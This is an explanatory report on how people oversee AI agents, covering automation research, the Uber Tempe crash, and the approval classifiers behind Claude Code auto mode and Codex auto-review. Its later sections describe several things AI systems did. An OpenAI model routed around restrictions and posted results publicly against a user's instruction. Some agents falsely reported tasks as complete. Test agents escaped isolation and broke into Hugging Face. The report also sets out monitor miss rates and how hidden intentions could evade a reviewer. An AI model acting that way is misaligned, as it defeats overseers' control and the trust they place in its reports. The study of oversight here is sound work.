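Few overseers could put numbers on $b$, $e$ and $c$ for a real agent. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose judging the task instead. Their framework, from Google DeepMind, covers people and AI systems on both sides. These are some of the characteristics they consider:

- Criticality: how bad a failure would be.
- Reversibility: whether anyone can undo the action. They want stricter controls on deleting a database than on drafting an email.
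- Verifiability: how cheaply someone can check the result. A mathematical proof needs little trust in whoever wrote it, while open-ended research needs a trusted executor or expensive oversight.
- Contextuality: how much sensitive background the executor needs. More context creates a larger privacy risk.

Judging by the formal models, an overseer makes fewer errors and causes less delay when the work is easy to check, which favours deferring to her. When a task needs a lot of context, the executor has a larger information advantage, which favours giving it more freedom. But the executor then also has more private data to leak, which can favour giving it less.

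Tomašev and colleagues also want trust to match an executor's real ability, and oversight to change with conditions. This is difficult because current models are often overconfident, so an executor's own confidence is a poor guide to how much freedom it should have. The number of executors an overseer has to watch also affects how closely they can supervise.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend a steeper "authority gradient" for irreversible tasks, meaning a larger gap in authority between the overseer and the agent. The term comes from aviation, and they acknowledge that a steep gradient can stop junior staff from raising concerns. They worry that AI agents, which tend to agree with whoever instructs them, will behave the same way. Their recommendation may therefore discourage objections just before an irreversible action, when they are most useful. An overseer can avoid this by keeping the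 final decision but requiring the agent to state any doubts first. They suggest something similar when they propose that agents challenge ambiguous requests. Their framework is a proposal, and they offer no experiments to show whether agents that followed it would make fewer mistakes.

### Does the delegator or the executor need more capability?

*Think Big, Search Small* (Cai, Zhao and Li, 2026) tested how to divide capability between overseer and executor. A main agent splits a question into smaller ones and sends each to a separate executor, which searches a fixed copy of Wikipedia and returns a short report. A third model, which stayed the same throughout, writes the final answer from the reports. The score was how often that answer exactly matched the reference answer on 3,869 questions, most of which required several pieces of evidence.

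With the smallest executor, which had 1.7 billion parameters, replacing the smallest main agent with the largest raised the score from 27.9% to 39.2%. Also replacing the executor with the largest one raised the score only to 41.8%. Cai and colleagues conclude that planning is the bottleneck and that designers should put the capable model in charge.

One question required finding an earl's paternal grandmother. The large main agent asked for the earl's father and then for the father's mother. The small main agent asked for the earl's mother, so its answer was wrong even though its executor correctly found her. The executor received only its own question, like the workers in Dayan and Hinton's maze, so it couldn't have noticed the mistake.

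The conclusion is weaker for mid-sized models. Cai and colleagues also report scores for systems that used the same model in both roles:

| Main agent | With the smallest executor | With the same model as executor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.3% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.9% | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.2% | 41.8% |

Replacing the smallest model with Qwen3-14B as main agent added 4.4 percentage points. Upgrading the executor to Qwen3-14B as well added another 4.3. The main agent mattered much more than the executor only with the two largest models, especially DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

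Training the executor for its narrow job was as effective as making it larger. The untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model searched more than once in only 11 of 6,348 tasks, while a much larger model did so in about 40%. After Cai and colleagues trained the small model on examples that required a second search, it matched DeepSeek-V4-Flash as an executor while using 37% fewer tokens. A larger model that others had trained to answer whole questions by itself scored lowest of all the executors when a language model judged the answers. Cai and colleagues suggest that it kept planning and searching instead of answering the small question it was given.

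The main agent in this study set tasks and read reports, but it never watched a search or interrupted one, so the results concern planning more than supervision. The executors also could do little harm, since misreading a Wikipedia article produces one wrong answer. A small model with permission to delete files could do much more damage by misreading a command, however good the plan.

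## Can people supervise something much faster than they are?

The off-switch game describes a human overseer with two numbers, an error rate and a delay. Experiments on people suggest that both can increase as the machine does more of the work, because a person who rarely has to act pays less attention and loses practice.

### Ten levels and four stages

In a 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale for how much of a decision a machine makes. The wording below follows the version that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000:

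| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it |
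| 10 | Chooses and acts without regard to the person |

A coding agent that asks before deleting a folder is at level 5. If it announced the deletion and went ahead unless the reviewer objected within ten seconds, it would be at level 6. This is a large step when the overseer is slow, because a distracted reviewer delays the work at level 5 but loses the folder at level 6.

The scale mostly describes how someone chooses an action, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens extended it to four stages of handling information. A hospital could automate any of them:

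1. Gathering information: a monitor draws attention to an abnormal symptom.
2. Analysing it: a program combines the symptoms into a diagnosis.
3. Choosing an action: the program recommends a treatment.
4. Carrying it out: a pump delivers the drug.

Each stage can have its own level of automation. For example, diagnosis can be fully automatic while the doctor alone chooses the treatment. Designers have usually fixed these levels in advance, and *What to Automate* (2013) attributes many of automation's unexpected losses in efficiency and safety to that practice.

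Some practitioners have not found the levels useful. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* describes airlines that wrote a strict hierarchy of levels into their policies and later dropped it. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, so the combinations don't form a single hierarchy.

### Bainbridge's ironies

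The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including the rare situations they couldn't foresee or solve. Because the machine does the routine work, the operator gets little of the practice those situations demand. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated plants need more training than before.

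Suppose a coding agent has maintained a payments program for a year and then fails to fix a rounding error. The reviewer has to fix it herself, in code she has hardly touched, and the error is probably difficult because the agent could not fix it.

The operator also has to watch for trouble. Bainbridge cited vigilance research in which even motivated people could not stay effectively attentive for more than about half an hour when little was happening. She also argued that if designers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person and take more factors into account. The operator then can't check each decision as it happens, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

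### What happens when the automation fails

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some students also had a computer aid, usually right, that prompted them when something needed a response. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. Some students also followed the aid's wrong advice even though the gauges, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it. Researchers call both errors automation bias.

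Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had people watch an automated engine monitor while they did two other tasks. Participants detected about a third of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it kept changing. People whose only task was to watch the monitor missed few failures, so the misses seem to come from dividing attention between a dependable machine and more pressing work. Many users of coding agents are in that position because they delegate a task so they can do something else.

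In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, ranked the results too, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of +1 means that every increase in automation went with a higher result, and −1 means the reverse. These are the averages:

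| Measure | Experiments | Correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

This pattern is called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. It was strongest in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action, with a correlation of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and her colleagues suggest that people stay aware of a situation by choosing what to do about it. If so, a reviewer who reads an agent's diagnosis of a bug and picks the repair herself would cope better with a failure than one who only watches the agent make repairs.

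The −0.90 is less reliable than it looks, because only two of those six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. The rankings are also based on which differences were statistically significant, so they can show that performance got worse but not by how much.

### Does the effect apply to experts?

Jamieson and Skraaning object that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Airline pilots did better with more automation, military personnel in one experiment did worse, and the other two groups showed no effect on routine performance. Of the four, only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect on that either. Jamieson and Skraaning also report their own results from licensed operators in a full simulator of a nuclear plant. With more automation, the operators' performance and workload stayed the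 same and their awareness of the plant improved.

Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) used a nuclear-plant simulator to test the lumberjack effect on experts doing realistic tasks. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that weaknesses in the simulation and its measures limited what the study could prove. Jamieson and Skraaning remained sceptical in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020).

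The trade-off has reasonable support for novices on laboratory tasks. It remains open for experts in complex work, largely because few experiments have tested them after a failure. In their 2010 review of automation bias, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found the bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it.

Better displays might help. NASA teaching slides repeat the trade-off and add that transparent automation, which helps people follow what is going on, can reduce the problems after a failure. Onnasch and her colleagues looked for this benefit in their 18 experiments and found none, but they had too few studies to rule it out.

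### Taking back the wheel

The most direct measurements of how long a person takes to resume control come from studies of drivers in partly automated cars. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when nothing urgent was happening. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds. A car travelling at 20 metres a second covers about 40 metres in the shorter time and more than half a kilometre in the longer one.

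A 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Bo Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over from an automated car faster when the situation was urgent, when they had practised a takeover before and when the car gave an alert they could hear or feel. They were slower when they were holding a phone or looking away from the road. A designer who plans for the average driver will therefore allow too little time for distracted ones. A fast takeover can also be a bad one, because a driver can have both hands on the wheel without understanding the traffic.

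Vasta and Biondi (2025) report in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that earlier studies disagree about how much automation distracts drivers. Some found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the automation on, but others did not. The findings on mental workload also conflict.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

In Tempe, Arizona, a test car with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The operator in the driver's seat could take control at any moment by steering, braking, accelerating or pressing a red knob. Uber's rules required her to watch the road with her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake.

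She had a television show streaming on her phone, and looked down for 34% of the time that the car was moving. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
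| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Returns to "unknown object", partly in its lane, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
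| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back from braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Hits the pedestrian at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The system discarded its record of the pedestrian's movement each time it reclassified her, so it kept treating her as a new object. It also was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

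Uber's engineers added the one-second pause so that the car wouldn't brake violently for hazards that weren't there. It gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. But the car didn't alert her when the pause began. After the pause, the system was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether, and by then it was too late to prevent it.

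That second was probably decisive. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away and travelling at 43 mph. Police tests measured its full braking at 0.92 g, which would stop it from that speed in about 21 metres, so braking fully at that moment might just have been enough. By the time the operator looked up, even an instant response would have been too late to stop the car.

Volvo had also fitted the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber had disabled them because Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and the braking 1.4 seconds before. The simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three.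 Jamieson and Skraaning point out that the car industry's standard levels of driving automation don't include emergency braking.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect the pedestrian and respond, so reaction speed alone doesn't explain the crash. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also called that distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop monitoring a machine because it so rarely fails. The operator had completed that route 73 times under automation, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

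Uber had made such lapses more likely to go unnoticed. Five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two operators to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed the footage of the operators. Afterward, Uber restored the second operator and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It also installed a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds.

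### People who check and still miss the error

The Tempe operator wasn't watching, but people who do watch can also miss problems. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents working on code. They ran tests and inspected the output, but often didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect (one that causes no visible failure). Sometimes they had that evidence but misread it.

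Suppose an agent changes how a program rounds refunds, so that customers lose a cent whenever the amount ends in half a cent. The program's existing tests use only whole cents. The reviewer runs them, they pass, and she approves the change. To catch the error, she needed a new test that included half a cent, since paying closer attention to the existing tests wouldn't have revealed it.

*Looks Fine to Me* distinguishes how well people think they are overseeing an agent, what they do to oversee it, and whether they catch the defect. Participants were about equally confident on every task, but how often they caught defects varied substantially. A company therefore can't find the weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are or by counting the tests they ran. The study recommends helping people recognise when the evidence they have can't support their conclusion. For example, a checkpoint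 might ask the reviewer to name a test that would fail if the change were wrong. In the refund example, the existing tests don't include one.

People can also help by steering the work as it happens. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites a study by Shao and colleagues in which collaboration between users and agents improved the results, whether the users were real or simulated. With simulated users, however, communication problems increased the number of steps.

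The way an overseer gives approval can affect what an experiment measures. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied web pages designed to manipulate their users. Each participant did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, on eight others. Participants watched recordings of the agent. Letting a recording play counted as approval, and skipping ahead counted as disagreement. This resembles level 6 on the ten-level scale, where the agent acts unless the overseer objects. Recordings remove the long waits of a live run, when a real user's attention is most likely to wander.

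It is hard to tell how far such results apply to daily work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most research on overseeing AI either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. Jamieson and Skraaning made a similar complaint about the older automation experiments.

### Setting the terms before the run

If people monitor badly, they could do most of their work before and after the run, as Baum and colleagues propose. Human slowness is only part of their argument. In their example, the agent that handles a research leader's correspondence declines meetings, each for a good reason. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week the refusals fall mostly on students who need supervision. A reviewer who checked every refusal instantly could still approve them all, because the harm comes from the refusals taken together.

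To prevent this, the research leader has to state beforehand that supervising students matters to her. Baum and colleagues use the term "normative agenda" for her written rules, values and conditions for handing a case back. The agenda also states the agent's purposes, and which comes first when two conflict. The conditions for handing a case back, called escalation triggers, might include an unfamiliar situation or high stakes.

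The record the overseer inspects afterwards has to show patterns and be short enough to read, since a million separate justifications would be useless to her. Her revisions also have to take effect before the agent repeats a mistake many more times. If current systems can't meet these conditions for a high-risk use, Baum and colleagues say the right response is to postpone deployment.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that people can rely so heavily on preparation. As with runtime rules, nobody can list every failure in advance. Thorough testing is too expensive for most companies, and reviewing only the final output misses errors. The paper concludes that people must assess an agent while it runs. Baum and colleagues accept that an agenda is never complete and rely on revising it. Revision is enough when the agent has declined a week of meetings, which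 the research leader can make up for, but not when it has already sent an unpublished manuscript to a journalist.

The agent also has to recognise when the agenda applies. Baum and colleagues cite evidence that language models handle ready-made ethical cases well but struggle to pick out what matters from irrelevant detail. Such a model could miss an escalation trigger. They also cite tests in which live agents reported tasks as complete when the system's state showed otherwise. An inspector who relied on the agents' reports would have missed those failures.

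Escalation also has Bainbridge's problem. The research leader would receive only the cases the agent couldn't handle, without having followed the correspondence that led to them. She could cope if each case could wait while she read the background. The driver of Uber's car didn't have time to catch up, because the alert sounded a fifth of a second before impact.

These objections show that rules written in advance will miss some failures, but the experiments on monitoring suggest that a person watching live would often miss them too.

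### What Article 14 requires

European law relies on both preparation and live oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. As appropriate, they must enable overseers to:

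- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or choose not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

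These duties don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. An agent that repairs ordinary business software would usually fall outside the high-risk category.

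Baum and colleagues argue that, for agents, "unexpected performance" should include patterns across many actions, such as the refusals that mostly affected students. On that reading, a provider would have to give overseers a way to see such patterns, and a log of separate actions would not be enough.

The requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias seems weak, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions don't prevent it. A provider could do more by testing whether overseers catch planted errors under realistic conditions, including long stretches when nothing goes wrong.

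## How is control divided in AI agents in use today?

Before Anthropic changed how its coding agent, Claude Code, gets permission to act, it tested whether users would refuse dangerous commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers used the agent in a practice environment without knowing which behaviour was being measured. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once testers had answered 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

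The testers weren't protecting their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a developer with a live database. But their decline over a session fits older research on vigilance. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have used the classifier unless the user or an administrator had already set another default. On 22 October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps on those plans.

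### Four arrangements and five roles

People who use coding and computer-use agents now choose among four main arrangements, and often combine them:

- Approval of each action: the agent stops before a command and waits for the user.
- Standing permissions: the user allows a class of actions in advance, such as running the project's tests.
- Automatic approval: a second model decides whether an action may go ahead.
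- Review afterwards: the agent works without stopping, and someone inspects the result. At Nuro, for example, research agents run overnight and return finished code changes for review by morning.

Standing permissions are easy to make too broad. A rule that allows any command beginning with "python" also allows Python programs that delete files or send them anywhere. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% had a rule allowing every command and 43% had one like the Python rule, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off altogether.

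Review afterwards is becoming automatic too. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents already write more code than people can check thoroughly, and describes a model at OpenAI that reviews this code. This works for unreleased code but doesn't help with a command that has already changed a live database.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by what is left for the user to do. The right-hand column gives a rough equivalent for a coding agent:

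| Role | What the user does | In a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Directs every action | Asks for one edit at a time |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any point | Edits the code alongside the agent |
| Consultant | Supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads | Answers the agent's questions |
| Approver | Responds when the agent fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs approval | Approves only the commands that the rules or a classifier refer to her |
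| Observer | Reads the logs and can press an emergency stop | Leaves the agent running overnight |

The word "approver" is misleading, because the role requires much less involvement than clicking through all 200 commands of a run. Later summaries differ on when the agent needs the approver. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) says this happens only when the agent meets an obstacle it can't resolve, while *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) says the agent needs her permission in specified risky situations. An agent that asked only when stuck would delete the folder of sample invoices without asking, since deleting a folder isn't difficult. The original framework includes both conditions and lets the user add her own before the run.

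A user's role can vary within the same product. For example, a Claude Code user can be a collaborator in the morning and an observer during lunch without changing any settings.

### What users do in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people divide control when they have the choice, using records from late 2025 and early 2026. One random sample contained 998,481 tool calls from agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. For Claude Code, the researchers could follow whole sessions, and one analysis covered 500,000 of them. The researchers could not read the records because of privacy rules, so Anthropic's model Claude classified them.

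In Claude Code, a turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in.

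The reasons for interrupting make this conclusion less certain. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. If those shares also hold for experienced users, they interrupt to inform or correct the agent in about 3% of turns. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. And users who approve each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so interruptions would rise somewhat when they stop approving each action, even if they watched no more closely.

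The agent also stops itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), or clarify a vague request (13%). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

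In customer-built agents, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Overall, 73% of calls appeared to involve a person and 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a run of 200 calls would contain one or two irreversible ones, few enough for a person to approve with care.

These logs don't show whether a user who never interrupted a session read every line or was away, or how many mistakes they missed. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months may have worked differently from the start, so the comparison doesn't prove that experience changed them. The customers' tool calls are even harder to interpret because Anthropic saw each one in isolation. It couldn't tell whether a financial trade was real or simulated, or whether someone reviewed it later. The 73% figure is an upper bound, because in checks Claude sometimes reported human involvement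 where there was none.

### How auto mode reaches a decision

Anthropic's announcement describes auto mode as sending each tool call through a classifier. The engineering account, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is more precise, and says that most actions never reach it. Each action goes through these steps:

1. If the action can't change anything, such as reading or searching a file, it runs at once. So does anything that a narrow standing permission covers. Auto mode sets aside broad permissions, like the one for all Python commands.
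2. If the action edits a file inside the project, it also runs at once, because the user can inspect and reverse the edit through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. On a first pass, the classifier answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the first pass flags the action, the classifier makes a second pass on the same material. This time it reasons before it answers.
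5. If the second pass also goes against the action, the agent receives a refusal with the reason, and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block.
6. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system hands the decision to the user. If the agent is running without a user interface, the system ends the run.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls. In the invoice example, it would receive the request to fix a test and the command to delete a folder, but not the agent's remark that the files were temporary. It would probably block the command, because its instructions treat anything the user hasn't asked for as unauthorised.

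Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision. It leaves out the results because a web page or file might contain instructions planted by an attacker. A separate check scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious. Without the explanations and results, the classifier lacks some relevant facts. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it. But adding them made the classifier worse in Anthropic's tests. Removing the user's messages as well gave the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

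Anthropic published these error rates for the original version:

| | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower second pass removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also clears some actions that were correctly flagged as dangerous. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, then over 10,000 actions the second pass would prevent about 810 needless blocks and let through about one more dangerous action. A needless block usually makes the agent try again another way, so most users would accept that exchange. Someone working on a hospital's patient records might prefer the 810 needless blocks to the one extra dangerous action.

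The 17% is about nine cases out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In a two-week exercise, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and the changes that followed cut the miss rate from 12% to 7%. Those attacks were deliberately malicious, so the result doesn't show whether the classifier has become better at recognising consent. Some customers add other limits. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Gusto sends its agents' requests to outside tools through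 a separate layer with tightly restricted permissions before auto mode evaluates anything.

### OpenAI's reviewer at the boundary

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files and networks it can reach. Codex runs commands inside the sandbox without review. When it needs to do something outside, a separate agent considers the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effects, then approves or refuses. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, auto-review changes only the reviewer and leaves the sandbox the same.

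Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use:

- 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no review.
- 720 cross the boundary, and the reviewer approves 713 of them.
- Of the seven refusals, four lead the agent to a safer alternative and three make it stop and ask the user.

The user therefore hears from the agent three times instead of 720. The reviewer uses a reasoning model every time, but the cost is manageable because only about 7% of the actions reach it. Anthropic limits the cost with its quick first pass instead.

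The two designs also fail in different ways. If the sample invoices were inside Codex's sandbox, the agent could delete them without any review, whereas Claude Code would send a shell command that deleted them to the classifier. But a sandbox enforces its limits without judging whether the user consented, so the agent's behaviour can't cause it to misinterpret a request.

In OpenAI's tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions prompted by certain kinds of planted instructions. These rates might be lower in real use, since Anthropic's classifier caught a larger share of its synthetic cases than of its real ones, though those two sets covered different kinds of action. OpenAI's reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This suggests that it rarely blocks requests users would allow, but it is not evidence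 of safety if the users approved them without reading.

Anthropic commissioned a comparison from Trajectory Labs, which tried to hijack both agents with planted instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of this gap comes from the models rather than the reviewers. Without a reviewer, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's models and 19.03% against OpenAI's. Auto-review therefore stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, whereas Anthropic's classifier had almost none to stop. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the comparison.

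Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled the reviewer. They also say that the reviewer does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary or do the harm inside the sandbox.

### From single actions to whole runs

Like AgentSpec's rules, an approver that judges one action at a time can miss a plan spread over many actions. OpenAI found this in 2026, while its staff were trying out a model designed to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for another way. In one case, it reached its goal through steps that could each look acceptable alone, although nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

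In another case, a user told the model to post some results only to OpenAI's internal chat, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to post them to a public website. After about an hour of trying, the model posted them publicly. OpenAI withdrew the post quickly by human standards, but it was too late because other participants had already read the post and used the method in their own entries.

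OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole run as it develops. If the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a restriction, it can immediately pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and decides whether to continue. The human, who is slower, only has to judge the cases the monitor flags. A false alarm delays the work but doesn't erase it.

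OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It gave no numbers and said the set of situations was small. It published this account on 20 July, the day it discovered that agents in a different part of the company had been involved in a far more serious incident.

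### What overseers saw in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from each other and from the internet. Instead, about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three outside researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. Their findings appear in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside their remit, so most of what is known about its alerts comes from OpenAI's own technical report. Together, the two accounts give this sequence:

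| Date | What the agents did | What overseers saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Took control of an internal software store | An alert led responders to the test. On-call staff advised that it didn't have to stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store, which went down | After another alert, responders found the intrusion and replaced the store |
| 7 July | | OpenAI restarted the tests |
| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board and found Hugging Face passwords | OpenAI didn't detect the activity |
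| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on the 13th |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Gained wider access to OpenAI's systems | An alert led OpenAI to the test, but not yet to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | | OpenAI made the connection, told Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

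OpenAI took nine days to connect the break-in of 11 July with its own agents. The agents' speed doesn't explain most of that delay. On 11 July, about 11 hours passed between the first access to files on Hugging Face's servers and the first command run there. A person who noticed the access and took an hour to respond could have stopped the break-in before any command ran.

An internal OpenAI team had watched an agent use a similar message board well before that, in late May, and the responders on 27 June also knew about one. But OpenAI says that even in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not recognize the significance of the messages. As at Knight Capital, the people who could have acted on the warning either didn't have it or didn't understand it.

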